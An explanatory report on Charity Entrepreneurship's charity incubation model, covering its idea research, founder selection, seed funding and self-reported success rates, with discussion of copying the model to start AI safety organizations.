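# Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation model and its use for AI safety organizations

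## The incubator and the terms used to judge it

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), a program run by the London-based nonprofit Ambitious Impact (AIM), helps people start charities. AIM picks the idea for a charity before it finds the founders, whereas most charities begin with a founder who already cares about a cause. Its staff research what a new charity could most usefully do, then recruit founders, pair them up and introduce them to donors who can pay for the first year. About 50 charities have started this way, most of them in global health and animal welfare. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, are interested in CE's approach because many of them think their field has too few organizations for the people who want to work in it.

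Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started the AI safety group Apollo Research, guessed in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the field had between two and twenty times as many capable candidates as places. The low end counts people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the high end counts those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn acknowledged basing this range only on impressions from hiring rounds. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the research training program MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. But applications can also rise because a program becomes better known, and many applicants may not be good enough to hire. Both writers note that they run organizations of the kind they want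 more of.

The nonprofit Catalyze Impact acted on this diagnosis and announced a pilot incubator for AI safety research groups, modeled on CE. Its initiator, Alexandra Bos, had finished in roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants in CE's selection process, according to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*.

AIM has stayed out of AI safety. When someone asked on an online forum *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023), AIM's co-founder Joey Savoie replied that funders had offered money for one many times, that money was not the obstacle, and that CE did not expect to work on AI in the future. No one on the staff ranked AI as their top cause, which Savoie put down to something close to epistemic skepticism, roughly the doubt that anyone knows enough about such risks to act on them well. So anyone who wants to use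 CE's method for AI safety has to copy it, and the method's track record comes from other fields.

### From Charity Science to Ambitious Impact

CE grew out of an earlier organization, Charity Science, which Savoie founded with Kat Woods. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *How Did It All Start?* (2021), their first project raised almost $400,000 for charities with a strong reputation for effectiveness. The team then came to think that founding another charity of that quality would be worth more than raising money for the existing ones, since a new one could do good directly and draw in new donors. In 2016, four staff spent six months looking for the best charity to start. They chose text messages that remind parents in India to vaccinate their children, and set up Charity Science Health to send them.

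The team had also published the other ideas from that research, and a reader got in touch who wanted to work on one of them, adding iron to flour to prevent anemia. Savoie encouraged the reader to found a separate charity instead of joining Charity Science. He supported the new charity, Fortify Health, with a $30,000 grant, an hour of mentoring a week and some introductions. Encouraged by how little help this had taken, Savoie found a co-founder, the researcher Karolina Sarek, and made CE its own organization. It ran its first formal incubation program in 2019.

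When it announced that program, Charity Entrepreneurship promised to recommend charities to start each year, as others recommend charities to donate to, and to train founders as the American startup program Y Combinator does. The first year focused on animals. For the second, it was considering mental health and the "far future", effective altruists' term for work on humanity's long-term prospects, so it had not always ruled out work close to AI safety.

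The program and the organization shared the name Charity Entrepreneurship for about five years. In February 2024 the organization renamed itself Ambitious Impact (AIM), because it also trained grantmakers and researchers and wanted one name for everything. Charity Entrepreneurship remains the name of the incubation program and the charity's legal name. In explaining the change, AIM said that hundreds of talented applicants did not quite suit the incubation program, and that it thought few people could make a career of founding charities. It also expected that the wider philanthropic world would soon limit how many charities AIM could launch, whatever it did about its own research and recruiting. AIM responded to the surplus of talent by preparing people for other careers. An AI safety incubator could still absorb a surplus indirectly if its founders hired people, but that depends on the new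 organizations growing, which a program can only partly influence.

Savoie gave notice in February 2025. After considering more than 100 candidates, AIM (2025) appointed Samantha Kagel as chief executive from December 1, 2025. Kagel had led the strategy and delivery of CE for the previous year and a half. Savoie and Sarek now sit on AIM's board, and at least five of its six trustees co-founded AIM, held a senior job there or started a charity through CE. In its audited annual report, published under its legal name, Charity Entrepreneurship (2025), AIM defends this kind of board as a source of experience and a check on management. That may well be right, but it also means that few outsiders can check AIM's claims about its own results before AIM publishes them.

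### Effective altruism, the evaluators and the funders

CE's founders, most of its money and its idea of success come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. AIM recruits at the movement's conferences and on its online forum. CE also applies the standard of good per dollar to career advice. Its *About CE* page values founding a charity at about the same as donating $200,000 a year to effective charities.

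Four organizations from the same circle come up again and again in the evidence about CE:

- GiveWell researches giving opportunities, mainly in global health, and recommends the ones it finds most cost-effective.
- Animal Charity Evaluators does a similar job for charities that help animals.
- Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of what their companies earn them, and is itself one of AIM's funders.
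- Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy on November 18, 2025, finds and funds projects for large donors, above all for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Good Ventures is AIM's largest funder. In the year to March 2025 it provided £1.95 million of AIM's £4.33 million in revenue, or 45%, and Founders Pledge gave another £287,000. AIM already depended on large funders by July 2022, when, according to the EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact* page, it had received nearly $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1 million from Effective Altruism Funds, a set of grantmaking funds within the movement.

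These bodies are also connected. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in 2017. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each have a senior figure from the other on their board, according to a page that GiveWell (2017) still updates. GiveWell also reports that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities that GiveWell recommends. Support from both for a CE charity is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two independent endorsements would be. Coefficient Giving has also funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so founders in that field would be pitching to some of the same people.

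### How to count good per dollar

The common unit of harm in global health is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health, and the total as the years lost to early death plus the years of health lost to illness. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health, and then dies thirty years early, accounts for 32 DALYs. AIM uses a similar measure for animals, the suffering-adjusted day.

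A cost-effectiveness estimate compares such benefits with their cost, so a charity that spends $100,000 and averts 5,000 DALYs has a cost of $20 per DALY. AIM's 2025 report gives that figure for both Respira Health, which offers digital rehabilitation to people with chronic lung disease in India, and Lead Research for Action, which runs studies to find the sources of people's lead exposure. A patient who completes the rehabilitation can breathe better, but a study helps nobody until a government or company acts on it, so the estimate for Lead Research for Action has to include a guess about what other people will do with its findings. The report's lowest costs per DALY, from $12 down to under $4, are all for charities that try to change government policy, and these estimates must depend even more on such guesses.

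Counts of people reached are no substitute. CE's founding announcement said Charity Science Health had assisted more than 200,000 families, while the 2021 history said it had helped over 10,000 people. The two figures may count different kinds of help, but neither document defines the term.

Evaluators need a common measure to compare a health charity with one that raises incomes, and for years they used cash transfers. The cash-transfer benchmark compares the good a charity does with the good the same money would do if donors gave it directly to very poor people. At "10x cash", $1,000 given to a charity does as much good as $10,000 given out directly. GiveWell (2026) calculates this from consumption. One unit of value is a doubling of consumption for someone who lives on $2.15 a day. A dollar of cash buys about 0.003 units, so a unit costs roughly $330 through cash transfers and about $33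 through a 10x program. Since May 2026, GiveWell has funded programs at 6x or higher.

The phrase "10x cash" has become ambiguous, though. GiveWell used to base its benchmark on the cash program of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households. New research then persuaded GiveWell that this program does three to four times as much good as it had thought. In November 2025, GiveWell stopped tying the benchmark to GiveDirectly but kept its value about the same. AIM's report puts ACTRA, a charity that uses cognitive behavioral therapy to reduce crime in Latin America, at 13 to 29 times direct cash transfers. AIM probably used the old benchmark, in which case GiveWell's higher estimate for cash would put ACTRA at only about 3 to 10 times GiveDirectly's program, with no change in ACTRA's own impact.

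GiveWell calls its own estimates "extremely rough" and relies on other factors, such as a charity's track record, when two estimates are close. A charity that has just left an incubator has no track record, so donors have little to go on besides the estimate and a judgment of the founders.

How much credit CE deserves for a charity's achievements depends on the program's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. If a new charity averts 5,000 DALYs, and the same founders and donors would otherwise have averted 3,000, the program's counterfactual impact is 2,000 DALYs. In Coefficient Giving's interview *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), Kagel describes AIM's approach as estimating what would not have happened if the charities had never existed, with an allowance for what the staff and money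 could have done elsewhere. This compares a world with the charities to a world without them. Estimating the incubator's own impact also requires an adjustment for founders who would have started their charity anyway.

In CE's founding announcement, one of its founders compares running CE with starting another charity. A new charity needs three to eight years before its founder can leave it to others, and in that time CE could launch two or three charities a year, or 6 to 24 in total. The founder did not claim to be 6 to 24 times better than the people CE would train, and so concluded that running CE was the better use of time. This calculation gives CE full credit for every launch, although the founder concedes in the same announcement that some participants would have founded something without help. The announcement's one counterexample is Fortify Health, which had said that it would not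 have started without the mentoring and the first grant. That statement is some evidence of CE's effect, but people are not very reliable judges of what they would otherwise have done, especially when they are grateful for the help.

### Incubators, accelerators and two kinds of AI safety work

An incubator helps people start an organization, while an accelerator helps an existing one grow. Many people use the words more loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Business Incubators and Accelerators in Entrepreneurship Support* finds no universal standard for either, and OECD's *What is business incubation?* observes that two very similar programs may describe themselves differently. The definition of an accelerator in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Innovation Accelerators* (2019) would fit much of CE, since it mentions a fixed term, a cohort, mentoring and a public pitch at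 the end. But those accelerators buy shares in companies that are already running, whereas most of CE's participants arrive without an organization, and a charity has no shares to sell.

Incubators and accelerators differ greatly in how much counterfactual impact they can claim. A company that enters an accelerator already exists, so the accelerator can claim only what it adds to the company's growth or chances of survival. An incubator can in principle claim the whole organization, provided the founders would not have started it without the incubator. AI safety programs do not always fit neatly into one category. Catalyze Impact planned its incubator after talking both to people who hoped to set up an organization and to people who already had.

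AI safety also covers two different kinds of work. Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes its aim as finding technical solutions that prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous behavior. For example, a new group might build tests that show whether a model deceives its users. AI governance deals with the laws, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI, such as export controls on advanced chips. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* reports that in January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely. People who design such rules often need technical training, but they succeed when an institution changes what it does, while researchers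 succeed when they learn or build something that makes AI systems safer. Governance groups have closer counterparts among CE's charities than research groups do, since several of those charities exist to change government policy on issues such as lead and road safety.

Neither kind of work has a measure comparable to the DALY. Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety for a decade, says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating when the ultimate goal, such as a lower chance of a global catastrophe, is very hard to measure. In those cases it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. CE, by contrast, largely uses cost-effectiveness estimates to choose its ideas and later to judge its charities. Does CE's method produce good charities that would not otherwise exist? Would it do so in AI safety, where founders and funders would have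 to recognize a good organization by other means?

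## How the program turns a list of ideas into funded charities

AIM starts each round with a long list of charity ideas and no founders. In two research rounds that ended around July 2024, its staff cut about 240 global health ideas to four and about 130 farmed animal ideas to three, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's 2025 annual report. All four health ideas have since become charities, including Respira Health and ACTRA. Only one of the three animal ideas, on farmed fish in East Asia, attracted founders in its first year. AIM offered the other two, a campaign for cage-free eggs in the Middle East and a project to prevent broken bones in laying hens, again for February 2026.

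### How AIM cuts the list

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* lists the stages of AIM's research process and the hours AIM allows for each. AIM adjusts the details for every round, but researchers still examine fewer ideas in more depth at each successive stage.

| Stage | Ideas left | Staff hours | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and background reading | – | about 250 | Choose criteria and a benchmark, learn the topic |
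| Generating ideas | 200–350 | about 50 | Ask experts and organizations, read widely |
| Quick prioritization | about 60 | about 190 | Two people rate each idea independently, for 2 to 12 minutes each |
| Sorting | about 15 | about 130 | Spend half an hour each on the evidence, the difficulty of execution and a rough cost-effectiveness estimate |
| Shallow investigation | 5–10 | about 150 | Write a report in 5 to 10 hours, interview experts, look for evidence against the idea |
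| Deep dive | 2–4 | 700–900 | Write a full report and send it to experts for review |
| Implementation report | 2–3 | 5–30 | Collect practical advice for the founders |

The process takes about 1,500 to 1,700 hours, roughly half of which goes into the deep dives. Each finalist gets 70 to 180 hours of work. About three-quarters of ideas fail the first cut, after two short ratings and perhaps some discussion. AIM must lose some good ideas this way. After a later round, which cut more than 300 health ideas to four, Charity Entrepreneurship warned readers not to assume that a rejected idea was a bad one. Some ideas had scored badly only because AIM knew someone else was already working on them.

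In a deep dive, researchers write out a theory of change, the steps by which the charity's work should help people, and judge the evidence for each step. They interview experts and work out who would support or oppose the charity. They choose a country with a weighted factor model, scoring each country on several criteria, weighting each score by the criterion's importance, and adding up the results. They also build a full cost-effectiveness estimate. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research*, an idea moves forward when the team has tried to discredit it and failed.

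Which ideas AIM picks also depends on what it is looking for that year. In 2020 and 2021 it wanted the most cost-effective health charities, which led it to policy work. Policy charities can do a lot of good per dollar but usually can't absorb much money. In 2022 AIM decided that GiveWell and others had plenty to give away, so it looked for charities that could absorb at least $5 million within five years while staying about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers, or roughly $100 per DALY.

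The team that does this work had shrunk to three full-time employees in the year to March 2025, when it recommended 12 ideas. AIM also trained 28 people in its 12-week research course in 2024, and their work contributed to most of the recommendations on income and growth. The course covers the tools above and a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. AIM admits in the training manual that it doesn't always keep to that vocabulary.

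AIM also revisits old ideas when it has better data. Ansh, a charity from an earlier round, helps hospitals in India provide kangaroo care, in which a parent holds an underweight newborn against the skin for much of the day. Most of the evidence for the practice comes from babies who got at least eight hours of contact a day, and Ansh's pilot found that some parents don't manage that. AIM slightly lowered its estimate of how many deaths the practice prevents, but still estimated a cost of about $50 per DALY and recommended a second charity, in Pakistan. Samantha Kagel told Coefficient Giving that AIM has since launched a kangaroo care charity in Nigeria.

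### From assumptions to an estimate

In early 2025 AIM recommended that someone start a livelihoods evaluator. This would do what GiveWell does, but for charities that raise incomes or improve education instead of preventing deaths. There are no trials of charity evaluators, so AIM had to build its estimate from assumptions, which it lists in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Establishing a Livelihoods Evaluator*:

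- The evaluator has a 56% chance of success.
- It moves 70% less money a year than existing evaluators moved on average in their first five years.
- The money goes to charities about five times as good as GiveDirectly.

From these, AIM calculated that the evaluator would produce 56 income doublings for every $1,000 spent. (The match with the 56% is a coincidence.) AIM counts one doubling when a person's lifetime earnings rise by twice what that person would otherwise have earned in a single year. *Lead batteries, differential learning and livelihoods*, the announcement of that round's ideas, gives AIM's bar as $30 per doubling, or about 33 doublings per $1,000, so the evaluator's estimated result is well above the bar.

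If an unsuccessful evaluator moves no money, the estimate is proportional to the chance of success, and the idea clears the bar as long as that chance is above about 33% and the other assumptions hold. It would also clear the bar if the chance were 56% but the recommended charities were only three times as good as GiveDirectly. Smaller errors in both assumptions would be enough to make it fail. With a 40% chance of success and charities four times as good, the estimate falls to 32 doublings, just under the bar.

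The evidence for these inputs is thin and doesn't seem to justify a figure as precise as 56%. AIM found evaluators that had directed between 6 and 31 times their own budget to charities, but thought the early ones had benefited from a lack of competition. Research on donors tends to show that information about effectiveness doesn't make people give more. AIM also surveyed 11 people who knew the field. They slightly preferred a livelihoods evaluator to two alternatives, but disagreed considerably about whether it could find money and staff. Two or three foundations or individuals had shown informal interest.

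The other ideas from that round have similar problems. AIM estimated that a charity lobbying governments to regulate lead battery recycling would produce 59 doublings per $1,000, almost the same as the evaluator. It assumed the charity would operate in three countries, with a 20% chance of success in each. If those chances are independent, the charity would fail in all three about half the time.

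Many randomized trials support differentiated learning, which groups pupils by what they already know instead of by age. But AIM doesn't know how much a gain in test scores raises later income, and its plausible values run from 10% to 40%. The estimated cost per doubling therefore ranges from $12 to $45, so it could be above or below the $30 bar. Estimates this uncertain can rule out bad ideas but are of little use for ranking good ones.

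### Choosing and pairing founders

AIM selects the 10 to 20 participants in each program from thousands of applications. Applicants for the round that starts in February 2027 went through up to five stages, which took up to ten hours in total, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*. They filled in a form in 15 to 30 minutes, then spent about three hours comparing their own career options within a framework that AIM supplied. They then completed a half-hour recorded interview, a second three-hour task on problems that founders face, and a one-hour conversation with AIM's staff.

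The staff care more about character and demonstrated skill than about credentials. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls a self-directed project an excellent sign. Kagel looks for grit, a focus on impact and a minimum level of people skills, though one co-founder can be stronger on these than the other.

Charity Entrepreneurship told applicants for 2025 that five years of use had shown its selection process to be highly predictive of the potential to start a high-impact charity. But AIM only sees how the people it accepts turn out, so it can't know how many good founders it rejects. After the first formal round, in 2019, Charity Entrepreneurship published the correlation between scores at each stage and acceptance to the program. The correlation was slightly higher for interviews than for test tasks. Other organizations can use these figures to see which stages AIM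 relied on, but not which stages identify successful founders.

AIM would rather leave a place empty than fill it with someone it doubts. *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders* (Williamson and Farestvedt, 2025) says that founder talent and fit are the biggest drivers of a charity's success. In the previous year's recruitment for animal charities, AIM hoped to launch three but launched only one. Because the cohort had so few animal founders, each had fewer potential co-founders to choose from, and two did not found a charity.

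Jeffrey Kursonis, a commenter, replied that AIM should fill the places anyway, since it had budgeted for them and no one can reliably predict who will succeed. Another commenter answered that much of the money behind AIM's charities would otherwise go to charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators recommend, so a weak new charity could do more harm than good. The second argument is strong if AIM can tell weak founders from strong ones. Williamson, who directs recruitment, believes that AIM wrongly rejects few people, but AIM could check this only by tracking some of the people it rejected.

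Kursonis also objected to handing founders an idea, arguing that people are most motivated by their own. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, thought that careful research was a much better guide than a founder's interests, and that willingness to take on an unfamiliar idea is a good sign in a founder. AIM mostly agrees with Tremlett. It occasionally admits people with their own idea if the idea meets the same standard as its own recommendations, but it announced on the EA Forum that for September 2026 it would take only applicants without one.

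The program is full-time and lasts about two months, mostly online, with two weeks in London. AIM pays for travel and provides a stipend for living costs, usually $2,000 to $5,000 a month. In the first weeks, participants take a fairly structured course on cost-effectiveness, budgeting, management and fundraising, and do short projects with one another. AIM has them try different partners and ideas to see which combinations work. Later they get much more freedom, and at the end they have two weeks to reach one large goal.

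Participants don't have to choose an idea before they arrive, and their choice of partner can change which idea they pick. Aaron Boddy, who co-founded Shrimp Welfare Project through the program in 2021, had hardly thought about shrimp before then.

When AIM's charities fail despite a sound idea, a common reason is that the co-founders fell out or worked badly together. AIM now tries to bring out conflict between potential co-founders early in the program to see whether they resolve it well or should separate. A project of a few days can't show how two people will get on after a year without results, but it is a better test than an interview.

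The founders also have some room to change the plan. By the end of the program, about a quarter of the charities depart from AIM's initial guidance, for example by adopting a different theory of change or having three founders instead of two.

### Seed grants and the money after them

Near the end of the program, each team writes a proposal with a budget. AIM's staff comment on it and then send it to the Seed Network, a group of about thirty individual donors. Most of them earn to give, meaning they take well-paid work to donate much of the income. AIM opened the network to new members in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Who was the funder that counterfactually resulted in LEEP*, asking for people who could give more than $10,000 a year and decide on new proposals within about nine days. Its members provided some of the first $60,000 for the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), which works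 with governments to remove lead from paint and became one of AIM's best-known charities.

Grants have grown since then. The four charities from the August 2024 cohort raised $647,000, or about $162,000 each, and the five from February 2025 raised a little over $650,000, or about $130,000 each. AIM now advertises grants of $150,000 to $190,000.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Become a charity entrepreneur* promises seed funding to about 95% of participants, but in the FAQ that figure covers only the proposals that AIM recommends to the network. It leaves out participants who never found a partner or whose proposals AIM held back. Coefficient Giving puts the share of participants funded at roughly 85%, which is probably closer to what an accepted applicant should expect. Either rate is far higher than most new charities could hope for. The high rate also suggests that the donors mostly trust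 AIM's judgment, since they have little more than a week to form their own. Participants who don't start a charity get two or three more months of stipend and help finding a job.

Until a new charity has registered, AIM uses fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and holds the new charity's money. Its main partner is Players Philanthropy Fund, an American public charity that opens a separate bank account for each project and lets American donors deduct their gifts from tax. AIM added a second sponsor, Anti Entropy, which gives projects more hands-on help. In its accounts, AIM generally treats a project as independent once it has a bank account in its own name and controls its own money.

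The next difficulty comes after about a year, when the seed grant has run out and large funders often want more results than a one-year-old charity can show. In March 2025 AIM secured a three-year partnership, the AMP Fund, that provides $500,000 a year for its charities between 12 and 36 months after launch. This is welcome but small. AIM launched nine charities through CE in the year to March 2025. At that rate, about 18 would be in that window at any time, and the fund could give each about $28,000 a year, or give three or four of them another grant the size of their first.

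Most of the mid-stage money will therefore have to come from elsewhere. AIM runs four funding circles, groups of donors who look for and support promising charities together. These circles gave out $5.8 million in the same year, including grants to charities unconnected to AIM. AIM is also considering its own grantmaking team, separate from the staff who coach founders, so that founders can be open with their coaches while grants still depend on results.

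AIM concluded that its main constraint had shifted from money to the supply of excellent founders. It wants to launch about 20 charities a year. If it succeeds, the same $500,000 will have to support about 40 charities, and mid-stage funding may well become the constraint again.

### Rounds for fundraisers and companies

AIM has also tried the format on other kinds of organization. From May to July 2024 it ran a round with Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities. The round produced five organizations, all of which raise money for such charities, in New York, Italy, Belgium, India and French-speaking Europe. AIM had planned the round as a one-off and was satisfied with it, although it doesn't expect any of the five to become a standout success.

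Founding to Give was a bigger departure. The 12-week program was for people who wanted to start companies and give away much of the proceeds. Ambitious Impact (AIM) was worried about limits on philanthropic money, but explained in *AIM (CE) new program* that these would matter much less for companies. It also hoped the program would bring in more mid-stage funding for its charities.

The program ran twice, in early 2025 and early 2026. AIM chose 38 founders from more than 3,000 applications, and they launched 24 companies. Each founder pledged to give effective charities half of any money they made from selling their company. AIM put the direct cost at about £260,000 per cohort, so the donations from one large sale could cover the direct cost of both cohorts.

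AIM surveyed the founders about what they would have done without the program. The median founder gave a 65% to 75% chance of starting something within three years anyway, so AIM deserves little credit for the companies' existence. The founders also said they would have donated roughly 10% of the proceeds from a sale. If that is right, someone who makes $10 million from a sale would give $5 million under the pledge instead of $1 million, and most of the program's effect would come from the pledge. These figures are the founders' own guesses, and the pledge produces no donations until a company is sold.

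Ambitious Impact (AIM) stopped running its Founding to Give program in mid-2026, though the founders had pleasantly surprised it. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* describes several versions that AIM would like someone else to try. One is an incubator for a single industry, such as healthcare in India, where founders could match with one another more easily and share customers and investors. Another is a program in San Francisco that starts hundreds of companies a year purely to generate donations. AIM thought the best versions would need different skills and connections from its own and would take it too far from its main work, so it chose to concentrate on nonprofits. It decided this before it could know whether the companies would succeed, so the closure is not much evidence for or against the idea.

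AIM was already returning to nonprofits. For 2026 it planned three CE cohorts, more than it had ever run in a year, including one for organizations that fill gaps in philanthropy. It recruited for cohorts in February and September 2026 and has announced two for 2027. AIM hopes each cohort will produce at least one "unicorn", a charity with exceptional scale and cost-effectiveness. It concedes that it doesn't fully understand what causes such successes, and for now it is launching more charities while it tries to find out. This emphasis differs from the 2021–22 research criteria, which put a clear margin over the benchmark first, then strong evidence and few ways to fail, and the highest expected value last.

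### Frontier problems: the animal round of 2027

AIM has changed its method for the cohort that begins on February 1, 2027, which will be the first to work only on animals. Most participants will choose a "frontier problem", a large problem that looks solvable but has no obvious ready-made solution. For example, egg producers kill billions of male chicks soon after they hatch. Machines that determine the sex of an embryo inside the egg already exist and are spreading in Europe, but the largest producers in Asia don't use them. The founders would need to find out why and what would change that. Another possible problem is the welfare of honeybees, which have no dedicated organization comparable to Shrimp Welfare Project.

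Researchers can't model the cost-effectiveness of a solution that nobody has chosen yet, so for this round they are assessing more than 100 problems. Ambitious Impact's *AIM's new approach to incubating for the animals* gives the criteria: how much good a solution could do, whether the economics would allow a cheap one, how strong the underlying evidence is, whether the important companies and regulators would help or resist, and whether there are several plausible solutions worth testing.

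The core program still lasts about nine weeks and ends with pairs of co-founders. But the founders now submit a plan for exploring their problem instead of a funding proposal. They then have three months, from April 5 to July 5, to talk to people in the industry and test possible solutions. AIM continues their stipends and adds a grant for costs such as flights and contractors. The founders ask for seed funding at the end, or earlier if they know what they want to build. AIM will still offer some fully researched ideas to founders who prefer them.

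AIM gives several reasons for the change:

- Animal welfare has far fewer well-tested interventions than global health, and other groups are already pursuing most of the good ones. It does have big problems that funders, companies or consumers would pay to solve.
- Founders who had to write a proposal after eight weeks could end up with a plan and budget that bore little resemblance to what they later did.
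- AIM suspects that its usual format puts off people for whom finding the solution is the best part of starting something.
- It has long thought that a round devoted to one type of charity would produce more leading organizations than a mixed one, and this is a chance to find out.

Alexander and Boddy (2026), in *Why now might be the best time ever to start an animal charity*, reported that the most recent cohort had an unusually high number of top applicants who wanted to work on animals, and that the EA Animal Welfare Fund, a major grantmaker in the field, had received more money in six months than in the previous six years. Eight months earlier, Williamson and Farestvedt had described a severe shortage of animal founders. Both pieces are appeals for applicants, so their claims should be treated with some caution.

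The new format mostly shifts research from AIM's staff to the founders rather than removing it. Two people working full-time for three months put in about 1,000 hours, more than AIM allowed for all the deep dives in a round in 2021–22. Founders can also visit farms and talk to buyers, which is hard to do from an office in London.

The drawback is that founders will judge their own idea after committing to the problem and to each other. A founder who drops the idea may have no charity to start, whereas a staff researcher loses nothing personally by dropping one. AIM's reviewers and the Seed Network, in its nine days, would then have to catch mistakes that the research funnel used to catch before anyone had a stake in the answer. AI safety founders would face much the same difficulty, and they also have few tested interventions to choose from.

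AIM's main example of the approach is Shrimp Welfare Project, whose co-founder Boddy is helping to run the round. One success, chosen afterwards from about 50 charities, can't show how often open-ended exploration works. AIM plans to send offers on December 14, 2026, and the first seed grants should follow in July 2027.

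## What the incubator reports about its charities

AIM first put a success rate on its charities in March 2023, when it had launched 23 of them. Its staff divided them into three groups in Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023):

- About 40% matched or beat the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their field, such as those that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators recommends.
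- Another 40% were in a "steady state". They were having an impact, but it was smaller or harder to establish.
- The remaining 20% had closed or might close in the future.

Of the 23 charities, about nine were in each of the first two groups and five in the third. AIM didn't say which charities were in which group, so outsiders couldn't check the division. It put every charity in the steady-state group for its first year. At least five of the 23 came from the 2022 program and were less than a year old, so the nine or so successes came from at most 18 older charities. In effect, AIM was claiming that about half of its older charities were among the best in their field.

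Charity Entrepreneurship's *Summary of our charities' impact*, written when AIM had launched 27 charities, explains where such ratings come from. They draw on evaluations by the charities themselves, AIM, funders and research groups. AIM looks for agreement among these sources, gives some more weight than others without stating the weights, and says it generally takes a conservative view. About 80% of the charities had survived, and about half of those were "on track" to lead their field. That is again 40% of all the charities, but the figure is now partly a forecast. In a question-and-answer session in September 2025, Savoie estimated that about a third of the charities become field-leading, compared with perhaps a tenth of those started by others in the movement.

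Some of the figures behind the ratings are simple conversions. AIM took a GiveWell analysis to imply that GiveDirectly averts the equivalent of one DALY for about $836. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project had estimated its own cost at $14 per DALY, so AIM divided the first figure by the second and rated the project 59 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. AIM noted that the two figures aren't quite comparable, since researchers have studied GiveDirectly far more closely. Later reports can omit such caveats and even misstate a figure's source. AIM first reported that Family Empowerment Media, which broadcasts family planning messages on Nigerian radio, had rated itself at 22 times cash and that Founders Pledge had rated it at 26. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our track record* attributes the 22 to Founders Pledge.

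Many of the multiples also assume a larger scale and lower costs than the charity has yet reached. In 2023 the team at Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India with WhatsApp videos and short calls from counselors, thought it could be 45 times as good as cash at raising well-being. Two years later, in Ambitious Impact's collection of charity updates, it reported that in 2024 each participant had cost about $140 and $1,000 had bought 6 WELLBYs. (One WELLBY is a one-point gain in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year.) Kaya Guides described this as 0.7 times "more cost-effective" than cash. But it also equates its target of 45 WELLBYs per $1,000 with about five times cash, so 6 WELLBYs must be about 0.7 times *as* cost-effective, which is worse than cash. It plans to cut the cost per participant to $25 by the end of 2026. That could well work, since most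 young charities spread their fixed costs over few people.

One of AIM's broader estimates can't be right as stated. AIM calculated that its average co-founder does as much good as someone who gives about $380,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, and that the best third do four times as much. If a third of founders did four times the mean, they would account for 133% of the total, and the rest would have to do harm on balance. Perhaps by "average" AIM meant a typical founder, not the mean. Its *About CE* page uses $200,000 instead of $380,000. AIM warns readers to treat all these numbers as very rough best guesses.

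### The objections of 2023

Several readers of the March 2023 post found 40% hard to believe. One compared charities with startups and expected something more like 5%. Savoie gave two reasons why charities should succeed more often than startups. Few charities compete on how much good they do per dollar, so there are many fairly easy ways to improve on them. A charity can also be much smaller than a startup and still count as a success. Savoie would count one that spends $1 million a year at twice the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top picks, whereas Y Combinator would consider a company of that size negligible. Savoie thought that, by the standards of startup investors, perhaps one in 25 of CE's charities had a significant chance of becoming very large.

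This is a good answer to the comparison with startups, but it changes what the 40% means. Most of the successes would be small, and only about one of the 23 charities would have a real chance of absorbing large sums. It also doesn't address the doubts of another reader, which came from experience with charities. Most of CE's charities were small and young, good organizations take years to build, and many charities achieve little or do harm. This reader suspected that some charities in the steady state category belonged with those that might close. Two of the charities placed in the steady state by default, Maternal Health Initiative and the Center for Effective Aid Policy, closed within fifteen months.

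Another reader asked whether AIM's measurement was circular. AIM picks an idea because its research suggests a high impact, helps someone carry it out, and then estimates a high impact, partly from the same research. Savoie agreed that this is a concern for nearly every organization that works through other charities. He thought the remedy was for evaluators such as GiveWell and Founders Pledge, which have no reason to favor CE, to compare its charities with the rest of their portfolios, although this would carry over any mistakes the evaluators had made. The reader replied that outsiders can catch faulty logic but probably rely on the same studies as AIM. If those studies are misleading, AIM and the evaluators will make the same mistake. The reader's argument is the better one, and Maternal Health Initiative soon provided an example of the problem.

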